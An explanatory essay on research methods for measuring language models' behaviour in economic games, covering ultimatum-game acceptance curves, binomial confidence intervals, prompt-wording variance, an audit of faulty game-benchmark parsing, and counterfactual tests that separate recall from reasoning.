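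The same study shows how using a single threshold instead of the whole curve can distort results. To estimate how much money the models gave up as proposers, Araujo and Uhlig assumed that an AI responder would reject any offer below the model's own average minimum. By this measure, GPT-5 mini lost 96% of what it could have earned when it advised a human playing against an AI. But they estimated that both its average offer in that case and its average minimum were a little under 1% of the sum, so offers that fell short by a fraction of a percentage point may have counted as rejections. Multiplying what the proposer keeps by the measured acceptance rate would avoid this problem, because a slightly lower offer would then be only slightly less likely to succeed.

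An experimenter could easily check whether a model's stated minimum predicts which offers it accepts. She would ask the model 100 times for the smallest offer it would accept, use the answers to predict an acceptance curve, and then make each offer in separate trials. If the model always says 1 but accepts an offer of 1 unit in only 60% of trials, its stated minimum isn't a reliable guide to its choices.

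### Changing the total sum

An experimenter can also keep the offer at a fixed percentage and vary the total. In a longer game that Bianchi and colleagues ran, Player 1's share rose to almost 79% when the total was $10 billion. They suggest that the responder may be willing to take a large sum right away even when the split is unfair. The final share is weaker evidence of this than acceptance rates at a fixed percentage would be, since Player 1 may have demanded more or Player 2 may have settled for less.

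The outcome of their buying and selling game also depended on the size of the numbers. When they multiplied the seller's cost and the buyer's valuation and budget by the same amount, the object sold for a smaller fraction of the budget. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) applies similar scaling to a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, where multiplying every payoff by a constant leaves each player's best reply unchanged.

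People are sensitive to the total too, although several earlier experiments had found that responders hardly changed their behaviour as the stakes rose. Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues (2011), in *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games*, doubted that this could hold for very large sums, because few people would refuse 1% of $10 million even if many might refuse 1% of $10. They used much larger stakes than earlier studies and a design that produced many low offers. As the stakes rose, people became less likely to reject the same percentage, and rejection rates approached zero.

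Whether this is irrational depends on what the responder wants and how often she makes mistakes. The table gives the logit model's acceptance rates for an offer of 20% with k = 1. The second responder is the proud one described earlier, whose hurt stays the same whatever the total.

| Responder | 2 out of 10 | 4 out of 20 | 20 out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish, with error | 0.88 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
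| Hurt pride worth 2.5 units | 0.38 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Fehr and Schmidt type, a = 1 | 0.02 | 0.0003 | 0.00 |

The selfish responder makes fewer mistakes as mistakes cost more. The proud responder goes from usually rejecting to almost always accepting, while the third responder becomes even more likely to reject. The human results fit the first two patterns and are evidence against the third, at least in this simple form.

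Varying the total can therefore separate explanations that a single acceptance curve can't. For example, it can distinguish a dislike of unequal shares from a fixed leaning towards "reject", because only the leaning matters less as the money grows. Swapping the labels on the answers would help distinguish the leaning from hurt pride, which varying the total can't do because both subtract a constant from the log odds of accepting.

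By this standard, the falling minimums of Gemma 3 and DeepSeek in Araujo and Uhlig's study are not clearly irrational, since a proud responder would also accept a smaller share of a larger sum. Llama 3.3's minimum fell slightly as the sum grew when either player was human. But when both players were AIs, its estimated minimum rose from about 2% of $10 to about 53% of $10,000, so it would accept 25 cents in the small game but refuse $5,000 in the large one. None of the responders in the table behaves like this, and it is hard to think of a sensible goal that would require it.

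This assumes that the model responds to the amount of money, not the size of the number in the prompt. An experimenter could check by running the full sweep with totals of 10 dollars, 1,000 cents and 1,000 dollars. The first two totals are worth the same, so a responder with any stable preference over money should accept 200 cents as often as 2 dollars. If a model accepts 200 cents more often, its apparent sensitivity to high stakes may only be a response to large numbers.

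## How much repeated trials can show

Bianchi and colleagues ran 20 trials for each offer, and the fourth premise of their argument is that this was enough to establish the shape of the curves. If GPT-4 accepted an offer of 1 unit in all 20 trials, its true acceptance rate (the share it would accept in unlimited trials with the same prompt and settings) could still be below 100%. A model that refuses the offer 10% of the time has a 12% chance (0.9^20) of accepting it 20 times in a row.

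### Intervals for small counts

A 95% confidence interval comes from a method that captures the true rate in at least 95% of repeated experiments. The exact binomial interval, also called the Clopper–Pearson interval, contains every true rate that would not make the observed count too surprising. If the true rate is p, the probability of 20 acceptances in a row is p^20, which equals 2.5% when p is 0.832. Lower rates make the result even less likely, so the interval runs from 83% to 100%. (The cut-off is 2.5% because the method allows that much error in each direction.)

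When a model accepts in some trials but not all, the interval takes two calculations. For 10 acceptances in 20 trials, the lower end is the acceptance rate at which 10 or more acceptances would occur 2.5% of the time. The upper end is the rate at which 10 or fewer would occur 2.5% of the time.

Many researchers use a simpler formula based on the normal distribution. If the observed rate is r in n trials, the interval is

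r ± 1.96 × √(r(1 − r) / n).

The two methods agree in the middle of the range but not near the top:

| Acceptances | Exact interval | Normal approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 48–100% | 100–100% |
| 10 of 20 | 27–73% | 28–72% |
| 16 of 20 | 56–94% | 62–98% |
| 19 of 20 | 75–99.9% | 85–105% |
| 20 of 20 | 83–100% | 100–100% |
| 100 of 100 | 96–100% | 100–100% |

The normal formula fails at 20 of 20 because it uses the observed rate to estimate the error in that rate. When r is 1, r(1 − r) is 0, so the formula gives an interval of zero width whether there were 5 trials or 100. A model whose true rate is 95% will accept all 20 offers 36% of the time, and the interval will then exclude the true rate. For GPT-4 in the two-turn game, rates near 1 matter most because its acceptance rate was about 1.0.

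The normal formula was standard advice not long ago. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) urged developers to report standard errors with their evaluation results, which few did. Miller based these errors on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent observations is approximately normally distributed. The advice was meant for tests with many questions. Miller calculated that a typical test would need about 1,000 questions to detect a difference of 3 percentage points between two models.

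Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, examined how normal intervals perform with fewer questions. In one example, several models, including the November 2023 preview of GPT-4 that Bianchi and colleagues used, took a 20-question tool-use test. Some of the intervals had zero width, and others extended below 0% or above 100%. In simulations where the true rate was known, nominal 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time even with 100 questions.

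The exact interval is usually a little wider than necessary. Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson interval, which adjusts the normal formula for small samples, or a Bayesian interval that starts by treating every true rate as equally likely. For 20 acceptances in 20 trials, the Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100% and the Bayesian one from 84% to 99.9%. The choice among these three intervals matters little here compared with avoiding the normal formula.

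These intervals limit what the acceptance curves can show. Twenty acceptances in 20 trials are consistent with a true rate of 83%, which a selfish responder in the logit model reaches at an offer of 1 with a sensitivity of about 1.6 rather than 3. In the three-turn game, selfishness and random error can't fully explain an acceptance rate below one half. But 20 trials can establish such a rate only if the model accepts five times or fewer, because six acceptances give an interval of 12% to 54%, which includes one half.

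### Comparing the games at one offer

Suppose GPT-4 accepted an offer of 2 in all 20 trials of the two-turn game and in 16 of 20 trials of the three-turn game. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of so uneven a result if the extra turn made no difference. There were four rejections in 40 trials, and any four trials would have been equally likely to contain them. The probability that all four were in the three-turn game is

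(20 × 19 × 18 × 17) / (40 × 39 × 38 × 37) = 0.053.

All four could equally have been in the two-turn game, so the two-sided p-value is twice this, or 0.11. By the usual standard of 0.05, a drop from 20 acceptances to 16 could easily be chance. A drop to 15 gives a p-value of 0.047, which just meets the standard.

However, the experiment compares the games at ten positive offers. With ten independent tests at the 0.05 level, the chance of at least one false alarm could be as high as 40%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.005. A drop to 13 acceptances is then no longer significant (p = 0.008), but a drop to 12 still is (p = 0.003). *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends deciding before the experiment which comparisons the correction will cover. Trials on a model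 are cheap, so a researcher can run many comparisons and notice only the striking ones.

The next table gives the chance of detecting a real drop, assuming the model accepts the offer in all 20 trials of the two-turn game.

| True acceptance rate in the three-turn game | Chance of 15 or fewer acceptances (p < 0.05) | Chance of 12 or fewer (p < 0.005) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4% | under 0.1% |
| 80% | 37% | 3% |
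| 60% | 95% | 58% |
| 40% | over 99% | 98% |

Running 20 trials will nearly always reveal a drop in the acceptance rate to 40% but will usually miss a drop to 80%. With 100 trials per offer, the result meets the corrected threshold if the model accepts 91 times or fewer. This would almost always happen if the true acceptance rate were 80%, and about two thirds of the time if it were 90%.

Bianchi and colleagues call the change in GPT-4's acceptance drastic, so it may well have been large enough to detect with 20 trials. Their further claim, that acceptance was "proportional" to how fair the offer seemed, needs far more data. If the acceptance rate rose in a straight line from 0% at an offer of 0 to 100% at an offer of 10, each extra unit would add 10 percentage points. Miller's sample-size formula can show how many trials it would take to distinguish neighbouring offers with acceptance rates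 of 50% and 60%. With a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the number of trials for each offer is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) / 0.1² ≈ 385.

### Fitting one curve to all the offers

Testing each offer separately wastes information, because the model's behavior may change in the same way at several offers. Suppose the model accepts every offer in the two-turn game. In the three-turn game, with 20 trials per offer, it accepts 16 times when offered 1, 17 times when offered 2, 18 times when offered 3, 19 times when offered 4, and all 20 times at every higher offer. The difference between the two games doesn't come close to meeting the corrected threshold at any single offer.

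But all ten rejections are in the three-turn game. If the extra turn made no difference, the probability that all the rejections at a given offer would be in that game is 0.053 at the lowest offer and 0.115, 0.244 and 0.5 at the next three. Multiplying these gives 0.00074, or a two-sided p-value of about 0.0015. This is a single test of whether the extra turn matters, so it needs no correction for ten comparisons.

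A fitted model can also estimate the size of the effect. Let x be the offer, and let G be 0 for the two-turn game and 1 for the three-turn game. The log odds of acceptance are then

α + βx + γG + δGx.

The extra turn changes the log odds by γ + δx, so γ and δ are both 0 if the turn makes no difference. The model describes all 20 acceptance rates for positive offers with four numbers, and each trial helps to estimate the whole curve.

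Fitting the curve to trials at several offers can make estimates much more precise. Suppose that in the three-turn game the true log odds of accepting an offer of x are −2 + x, so the model accepts offers of 1, 2 and 3 at rates of 27%, 50% and 73%. With 20 trials at an offer of 2 alone, a typical result of 10 acceptances gives an interval of 27% to 73%. If the researcher fits the curve to 20 trials at each of the ten positive offers, the interval at an offer of 2 narrows to about 37% to 63%. Getting an interval that narrow from trials at that offer alone would take about 56 trials.

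This precision depends on the curve having roughly the assumed shape, and the data may not show whether it does. Suppose the model accepts offers of 1 to 5 in 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20 of 20 trials, exactly in proportion to the offer. An S-shaped logit curve with log odds of −2.5 + 1.1x predicts 4.0, 8.5, 13.8, 17.4 and 19.1 acceptances. Every count is within two of the prediction, so with 20 trials per offer, even data that fit a straight line perfectly couldn't rule out this curve.

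If the language model accepts every positive offer in the two-turn game, the fit keeps improving as the estimated acceptance rate approaches 100%. The best-fitting values of α and β are then infinite, and the software may report huge estimates with meaningless standard errors. A Bayesian model with a mild prior avoids this problem, and so does the exact test across offers.

### Repeating a prompt and rewording it

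All these calculations treat the trials as independent draws. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) acknowledges that fresh answers to the same prompt may be independent draws from that model's possible answers, but warns against counting them as if they came from different people. Twenty trials of one prompt share the same model and wording, whereas twenty people bring different histories to the game. The interval for 20 acceptances therefore describes how often the model accepts with that exact wording, not how often it would accept if the same instructions were worded differently.

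Recent evidence suggests that wording often matters more than chance. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) compared pairs of answers to the same wording with pairs of answers to different but equivalent wordings. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and test, the pairs from different wordings more often contained one right answer and one wrong one. For Qwen-3 8B on TruthfulQA, this happened in 6.6% of pairs with the same wording and 17.2% of pairs with different wordings.

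Repeating the same prompt at temperature zero may add almost no information. In the same study, repeated runs at that setting differed in correctness in only 0.2–4.9% of cases, so twenty acceptances may amount to a single observation. *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (2025) found that low temperatures produced little or no variation in the answers, which led to overestimates of effect sizes.

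Lowering the temperature also doesn't remove the variation between prompts, and Miller shows that doing so can increase this variation. Suppose the probability of accepting an offer of 2 varies uniformly from 0 to 1 across wordings, which gives a variance between wordings of 1/12. If the answer is one word, temperature zero turns every probability above one half into certain acceptance and every one below it into certain rejection, which triples the variance to 1/4. A researcher who used a single wording would get the same answer every time, but that answer would depend on the wording she chose.

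The effect of wording on precision can be calculated in the same way. If an experimenter uses W wordings with K trials each, the variance of the average acceptance rate is

v / W + s / (WK),

where v is the variance of the true rates between wordings and s is the average variance of a single answer within a wording. More trials reduce only the part that depends on s. For example, suppose the true rates for an offer of 2 average 50% across wordings, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Then v is 0.04, s is 0.21, and the typical error of the estimated average is:

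| Wordings | Trials per wording | Total trials | Typical error (one standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 22 points |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 20 points |
| 20 | 1 | 20 | 11 points |
| 10 | 20 | 200 | 7 points |

Fifty times as many trials with one wording hardly help, while spreading the original 20 over 20 wordings halves the error.

Survey statisticians measure this loss of information with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of trials per wording and ρ is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between wordings. In the example, ρ is 0.16, so the design effect for 20 trials of one wording is about 4. Those trials give about as much information as 5 trials that each use a new wording. If ρ were similar for a model that accepted 20 times out of 20, its acceptance rate across other wordings would be about as uncertain as if it had accepted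 in 5 out of 5 such trials, which gives an interval of 48% to 100%.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested the design effect on real evaluations. In one of them, the maths problems came from templates, each with several variants. With 100 problems from 100 templates, the standard deviation of a model's score was 2.7 percentage points. With 100 problems from ten templates, ten variants of each, it was 9.2 points. Ordinary 95% intervals didn't widen to reflect this and contained the true score only 51% of the time.

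An experimenter who uses one wording can't estimate ρ from her own data. Qiu found an extreme version of this problem in a coding test. When all 40 tasks came from one software repository, intervals based on resampling repositories never contained the true score, because there was only one repository to resample. He recommends estimating ρ from a pilot study or earlier results, and found that intervals widened to account for ρ contained the true score about 94–95% of the time on this test. For the ultimatum game, the experimenter could pilot ten wordings at two or three offers, then decide how many wordings the full sweep needs.

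Repeated trials are still necessary. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) warns against the opposite mistake of collecting one answer to each wording and attributing all the differences to the wording. If a model had a 50% acceptance rate for every wording, a single trial of each would produce acceptances for some and rejections for others, and the wording would appear to matter. To separate the effect of wording from sampling noise, an experimenter needs several wordings and several trials of each. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) measures the two separately, using ten runs of one wording for sampling noise and 30 variants at temperature zero for sensitivity to wording.

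A few runs can be enough to estimate how a model's answers are structured. Three gave fairly stable estimates in *Beyond Value Benchmarks* (2026), which has models sort statements about values. But repeating one prompt doesn't show how much the answers depend on its wording. In the same paper, GPT-5.1's average answers to differently worded prompts had a rank correlation of only 0.099 at temperature zero and 0.302 at 0.7.

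The wordings must describe the same task, and *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) also requires them to keep the same answer format, level of reasoning and scoring method. It distinguishes variation that shrinks with a larger sample, such as variation between wordings, from the effects of fixed choices, such as the temperature and the model. An experimenter who runs every trial at a temperature of 0.7 can't average away the effect of that choice, and should report results at other temperatures separately.

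The ultimatum experiment should use each wording in both games and change only the rules about turns. If one wording makes the model more willing to accept in both games, that effect largely cancels out when the experimenter compares the games. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) finds that this kind of pairing can reveal much smaller differences.

The coin-toss calculation from Ali's voting study works here too, with wordings in place of games. Five wordings that all show lower acceptance in the three-turn game give a two-sided p-value of 2/2^5, or 0.06, while six give 0.03 and ten give 0.002. So if an experimenter wants to use this test to generalise beyond her own wordings, she needs at least six to get below the usual 0.05 threshold, however many trials she runs with each.

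### An audit of 1,855 games

Statistical tests assume that the recorded choices are the model's own and that the researcher has the right benchmark. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, found that neither assumption held for their own earlier results. They had collected 1,855 games played by seven models, including GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2 Thinking, and published conclusions about each model's strategic abilities. They then compared the data with the raw transcripts and withdrew many of those conclusions.

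The main problem was a limit of 1,024 tokens on each reply. Models that reason privately before answering often used up the limit before they wrote an answer, so the reply came back empty or cut short. The program that read the replies didn't report an error. In a bluffing game called Strategic Claim, it substituted a fixed move for 1,274 of Kimi K2's 1,280 moves and 1,101 of GPT-5-mini's 1,280.

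The invented moves looked like meaningful behaviour. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the program recorded each empty reply as a defection, which affected 1,498 of Kimi K2's 1,920 moves. The first version of the paper credited Kimi K2 with "strategic defection timing". In an auction, the program replaced missing bids with half the item's value, which is also the equilibrium bid. This affected about 89% of Kimi K2's bids, so it appeared to bid perfectly even though it had mostly failed to answer.

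The errors also distorted the results of models that had answered properly, because some of their opponents' moves were invented. Wins over these opponents had raised their ratings in the bluffing game by 43 to 176 points. The first version had reported that models good at bluffing were bad at judging what a partner knew, with a correlation of −0.95. After removing the invalid data, Pechon-Elkins and Chun could compare only four models. The correlation was −0.36, with an interval from −0.96 to 0.85. Four models can be ordered in only 24 ways, so the smallest p-value their exact test could give was 2/24, or 0.083. They concluded that the data could not show whether the two skills were related.

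The reference solution to the bluffing game was also wrong. Each player privately receives a number from 1 to 6 and claims a number at least as high. The player with the higher claim earns 3 points. A player may also challenge the other's claim. The challenger gains 4 points if the claim was a bluff and loses 2 if it was true. The first version gave 0.340 as the equilibrium bluff rate for players holding a 1, 2 or 3, but its calculation used different payoffs from the program's.

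Pechon-Elkins and Chun solved the game again with the actual payoffs. In the equilibrium they found, a player with a 1 claims 5 or 6 at random, a player with a 2 claims 3 or 4 at random, and everyone else tells the truth. A claim of 6 then comes from a bluffer with probability 1/6 × 1/2 = 1/12 and from an honest player with probability 1/6, so one third of such claims are bluffs. Challenging one earns 4 × 1/3 − 2 × 2/3 = 0 on average, so the other player is willing to challenge only some of the time. Players with a 1 or 2 always bluff and players with a 3 never do, so the bluff rate is 2/3 for low numbers and 1/3 for all six numbers. Pechon-Elkins and Chun did not show that this equilibrium is unique, so there may be others.

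Together, the two errors made the prediction look confirmed. In the last two rounds, the recorded bluff rate for low numbers was 0.344, very close to the incorrect target of 0.340. This rate included the invented moves, which never bluffed and so lowered the average. Among real answers the rate was 0.515, which isn't close to either the incorrect target or the correct one.

A model's average behavior can be close to the correct target even when its behavior in specific cases is far from it. Across the main set of games, Claude Haiku bluffed 73% of the time when it held a low number, not far from the equilibrium rate of two thirds. But it bluffed 50% of the time with a 1, 82% with a 2 and 88% with a 3, whereas the equilibrium rates are 100%, 100% and 0%. An average acceptance rate could hide a similar mismatch in the ultimatum game, which is another reason to report the whole curve.

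In the audit, Pechon-Elkins and Chun also tested a version of the logit model that they had fitted to the choices in each game. They compared its predictions for games not used in the fitting with those of a much simpler model, which assumed a constant bluff rate for each player. The constant rate predicted the choices better for every language model with usable answers. The logit model's sensitivity parameter therefore shouldn't be read as a measure of rationality in this game, even though the software produced precise-looking estimates of it.

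The last part of the audit concerns wording. GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku each played the bluffing game against copies of themselves under three descriptions of the same rules, with 10 games per description. The table gives the bluff rates for low numbers.

| Description | GPT-4o-mini | Claude Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Original, in the language of claims and challenges | 0.08 | 0.59 |
| Formal, as an academic description | 0.67 | 0.59 |
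| Minimal, with only the payoffs | 0.65 | 0.58 |

GPT-4o-mini looks honest under the original description, with a bluff rate of 0.08, but it bluffs more than Claude Haiku under the two new ones. Each rate comes from about 100 decisions, so more trials with the original description would only have made the estimate of 0.08 more precise. The original paper reported a bluff rate of zero for both models under both new descriptions. This was another error, because the analysis program looked for the moves in a field that the new prompts had left out and recorded zero when it found none.

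The rewording changed more than the style. Only the original description used the word "bluff" and gave an example of one, while the others showed the range of permitted claims each round. So we can't tell from the experiment which difference affected GPT-4o-mini.

### Checks for the ultimatum game

The same kind of recording error could produce a false result in the ultimatum experiment, where GPT-4's replies were limited to 400 tokens. Suppose a program records every empty or incomplete reply as a rejection. A three-turn game gives the model more to discuss, so its replies may reach the limit more often than in the two-turn game. If the model also writes more when an offer is low, the false rejections will be concentrated at low offers. Even if the model would have accepted every offer, its recorded acceptance rate would then be flat in the two-turn game and rise with the offer in the three-turn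 game, which is the pattern Bianchi and colleagues found. Nothing shows that this happened to GPT-4, but anyone repeating the experiment should check for it.

The experimenter should save every raw reply and record three outcomes: acceptance, rejection and no valid answer. Leaving out invalid answers can bias the results, because the model may fail more often on some offers than on others. Suppose 20 trials produce 14 acceptances, 2 rejections and 4 empty replies. The acceptance rate among valid answers is 88%, but the rate for all 20 could be from 70% to 90%, depending on what the missing answers would have been. If the difference between the games disappears at one end of that range, the experimenter should raise the token limit and run the trials again. When there are too few valid answers to estimate anything, the experimenter should record the result as missing, not zero, as *Measurement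 Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* does with refusals.

The experimenter should also check the solution against the program that runs the game, not just a written description of it. In the prisoner's dilemma that Pechon-Elkins and Chun audited, every game lasted 15 rounds, but this was not in the players' prompt. Backward induction from the last round was therefore the wrong standard for judging their choices. In the three-turn ultimatum game, the experimenter should confirm that the prompt identifies the last turn and that the program ends the game with nothing for either player if the last offer is rejected.

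Before testing any model, the experimenter can run the whole system on simple programs whose behaviour is known. A program that always accepts should produce a flat curve at 1 in both games, and one that accepts only offers of 4 or more should produce a step. A program that returns empty replies should produce no curve, and if it does produce one, the parser is recording choices that the program did not make.

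## Recalling a known game or working out an unfamiliar one

The argument's fifth premise is that GPT-4 accepted low offers in the classic game because it recalled the known answer, not because it worked the answer out. Both routes lead to the same choice in the classic game, so more trials of that game can't tell them apart. They predict different results when an experimenter changes the game:

| Change | A model that recalls the answer | A model that works it out |
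|---|---|---|
| The game loses its name | is right less often | is right as often as before |
| The moves get new labels | is right less often | is right as often as before |
| The payoffs change, but the name and labels stay | gives the old answer | gives the new answer |

Removing the game's name is the weakest of these tests, because a model may recognise a famous game from its rules alone. Changing the payoffs is a stronger test, as long as it changes the right answer.

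The inference has limits in both directions, because a remembered rule can be correct and can cover new games. A player who had memorised "take any positive offer when no move follows" would play both the two-turn and the three-turn game perfectly. In such cases it is hard to separate recall from computation. Long division is also a remembered procedure, but we would not say that a person who applies it to new numbers is reciting. A test of rationality should therefore check whether the answer depends on the payoffs and rules in the prompt.

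Failure on a changed game also doesn't prove that the model had only memorised the original. The model may have misread a rule, understood the new game but made an arithmetic mistake, or chosen well but written its choice in a form the parser rejected. An experimenter has to check for each of these before drawing that conclusion.

### Changing the assumptions behind a familiar task

The general method comes from research on tasks other than games. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) gave language models familiar tasks under unfamiliar assumptions, such as addition in base 9 instead of base 10. In base 10, 27 + 35 is 62, but in base 9 it is 63, because 7 + 5 is one nine and three left over. A model that knows how to add should manage both, while one that has mostly memorised sums will do much better in base 10.

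*A Survey of Reasoning with Foundation Models* (2023) represents such a task as a function that turns an input x into an output y, given a set of assumptions w. The experimenter keeps the task and x fixed and changes w. In the ultimatum experiment, x is the final offer and w is the set of rules about turns.

According to the survey, Wu and colleagues tested GPT-4, Claude and PaLM-2 on 11 tasks. They found that the models did substantially worse under the unfamiliar assumptions, whether or not the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. They also asked a simple question to check that the model had understood the change. For base 9, the question might be what number comes after 18 (the answer is 20). GPT-4 usually passed these checks, so misunderstanding can't explain most of its drop in performance.

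In most cases, though, the models still did better than chance. A score between chance and the ordinary level is hard to explain by pure recall or by a fully general method. A model may work out some answers and recall others, or it may have a general method that it applies unreliably. The models tested were from 2023, the same period as the GPT-4 that played the ultimatum game, so the results make the fifth premise plausible for that model but don't test it.

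The familiar part of a game may also be its story. In *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models*, Lorè and Heydari (2023) varied a game's payoffs and the story around it to see which influenced the models' choices more. GPT-4 and LLaMa-2, an open model from Meta, responded to both.

If a model's choices change with the story around a game, that is only weak evidence that it is recalling the game, because people's choices change too. Lorè and Heydari cite an experiment in which people chose differently depending on whether the researchers presented the same game as a Wall Street venture or a community one. Such a change can be reasonable, because a player who prefers to cooperate with cooperators has to guess what the other player will do, and the story may help her guess. The responder in an ultimatum game moves last and has nothing to guess, so it would be harder to justify changing her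 answer because of the story.

### Famous games with new names and payoffs

In *Evaluating Counterfactual Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Georgousis, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2026) changed names and payoffs separately in two famous games. Models from 2024 and 2025 played 16 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma and 24 of rock-paper-scissors, usually with five repetitions. Each model played against copies of itself and against simple programs. The prompt listed the payoffs and told the model to maximise its points.

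In their prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 4 points each and two defectors get 2 each. If only one player defects, the defector gets 6 and the other gets 1. Defecting is still the dominant choice in a single round.

One variant keeps these payoffs but renames the moves "stag" and "hare". Another keeps the original names but uses the payoffs of the Stag Hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag only together but either can catch a hare alone. Two cooperators get 6 each, and a lone defector gets 4. If p is the probability that the other player cooperates, cooperating is worth 1 + 5p and defecting is worth 2 + 2p, so cooperating is better when p is above one third. Georgousis and colleagues call mutual defection the safer equilibrium of this game, but with these payoffs a player should cooperate if they have no idea what the other will do and so set p at one half.

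The final variant changes both names and payoffs, which produces the ordinary Stag Hunt. The table gives average points against another copy of the same model, calculated from the published scores for three styles of prompt. (Two of the paper's results tables appear to carry each other's captions. One lists scores of 96 for both players under prisoner's dilemma payoffs, but two players can earn at most 8 points per round between them in that game. The columns below correct for this.)

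| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Same payoffs, Stag Hunt names | Stag Hunt payoffs, original names | Stag Hunt payoffs and names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 64 | 64 | 96 | 96 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 64 | 64 | 95 | 96 |
| Mistral Large | 62 | 53 | 68 | 88 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, with thinking | 37 | 35 | 72 | 77 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 34 | 34 | 42 | 38 |
| *Cooperation in every round* | *64* | *64* | *96* | *96* |
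| *Defection in every round* | *32* | *32* | *32* | *32* |

Georgousis and colleagues conclude that changing the payoffs exposed more failures than changing the names. They take the scores of 96 as a sign that the strongest models are sensitive to incentives.

That reading of the 96s is doubtful. Claude Sonnet 3.5 cooperated with its copies in every round of both the prisoner's dilemma and the Stag Hunt, even though the change in payoffs altered the best move for a selfish player in a single round. Its score rose only because cooperation has a higher payoff in the Stag Hunt.

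A remembered rule could explain these results. The best-known strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma is tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. Two players using it would cooperate throughout in either game. It would earn 31 points against a program that always defects and 54 to 56 against one that alternates between defecting and cooperating. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 3.7 and Llama 3.3 averaged about 30 and 56 against these programs in the original game. But Claude Sonnet 3.7 averaged 61 against the alternating program when prompted to reason step by step. Defecting every time would have earned 64, so the model had partly worked out how to exploit that opponent.

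Claude Sonnet 4 with thinking, which Georgousis and colleagues describe as unstable, provides the better evidence of sensitivity to payoffs. It mostly defected in the prisoner's dilemma. If it had cooperated as rarely with the Stag Hunt payoffs, it would have earned about 41 points, but it earned 72. The names were the same in both games, so the payoffs must have changed its behaviour. DeepSeek-R1 changed much less and scored low, but its play isn't clearly irrational, because defecting is the best reply to a copy that keeps defecting.

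Mistral Large's results look most like recall. With Stag Hunt payoffs, it earned 20 points more when the moves had their usual Stag Hunt names, a difference of more than four standard errors. But names can also help players who reason, because both copies of the model see the word "stag" and each may expect the other to choose it. A coordination game is therefore a poor test of whether names matter only through memory.

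### Rock-paper-scissors with a larger prize

Rock-paper-scissors avoids this problem because one player's gain is the other's loss, so the players have nothing to coordinate. In the ordinary game, the winner gains 1 point and the loser loses 1, and the equilibrium is to play each move a third of the time.

Georgousis and colleagues first reversed which moves win in rock-paper-scissors, so that rock beats paper. The equilibrium is still to play each move a third of the time, so a model that had memorised "play at random" would pass. The reversal matters only against a predictable opponent, where a model that still assumes paper beats rock will lose.

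They then restored the usual rules but tripled the stakes when rock meets paper, so that paper wins 3 points and rock loses 3. This does change the equilibrium. Suppose the opponent plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s. The expected payoffs are:

- rock: s − 3p
- paper: 3r − s
- scissors: p − r

The game has the same payoffs for both players, so neither can expect to gain in equilibrium, and each move must earn 0 on average. Setting the average payoff for scissors to 0 gives p = r, and doing the same for rock and paper gives s = 3p and s = 3r. The probabilities add up to 1, so r and p are each 1/5 and s is 3/5.

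Most people would probably not guess that a good player uses scissors, which plays no part in the tripled outcome, three times as often as either other move. The larger prize makes paper attractive and rock dangerous, and scissors beats paper. Georgousis and colleagues write that successful play requires favouring the outcomes with higher rewards, but this is wrong for the equilibrium. They don't give the new probabilities.

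They report that many models still played each move about a third of the time, as a model repeating the textbook answer would. An opponent who noticed could play paper every time and win an average of 2/3 of a point per round, or 16 points over 24 rounds. The mistake wouldn't show in the models' total scores, because two copies of the same model average about 0 against each other however badly they play. It wouldn't show against a perfect opponent either, since every move earns 0 on average against the equilibrium mixture. An experimenter has to look at how often the model plays each move.

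The results might also understate what the models could do. Georgousis and colleagues report a 50-token output limit, which leaves room for only a sentence or two of written working, and solving this game takes more than that. The repeated prisoner's dilemma needs less calculation, which may be another reason the results differ between the games.

### Payoff tables without a name

Exploitability is a numerical measure of this kind of mistake. In *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026) used it to test models on games with no name, story or history.

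Each game was a square table of random whole numbers from −9 to 9. One player chooses a row and the other a column, and the number where they meet is what the column player pays the row player. The model had to give a strategy for each player, as a list of probabilities. If A is the table, p the row player's strategy and q the column player's, exploitability is

max(Aq) − min(pA).

The first term is the most the row player could earn against q, and the second is the least the row player could earn by playing p. The two are equal only in equilibrium. Nie and colleagues divide the difference by twice the range of payoffs in the table, so that games with large and small payoffs are comparable. An answer succeeds if the result is below 0.10.

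In rock-paper-scissors with the tripled stakes, suppose a model has both players choose each move a third of the time. The row player could earn 2/3 by switching to paper, and the column player could hold the row player to −2/3 by doing the same. The difference is 4/3. The payoffs range from −3 to 3, so the score is (4/3)/12, or about 0.11, and the answer just fails. If the model instead has both players choose paper 60% of the time and the other moves 20% each, the difference is 0.8 and the score is about 0.07. That answer would succeed even though the equilibrium has both players choose scissors 60% of the time, so the standard is fairly lenient.

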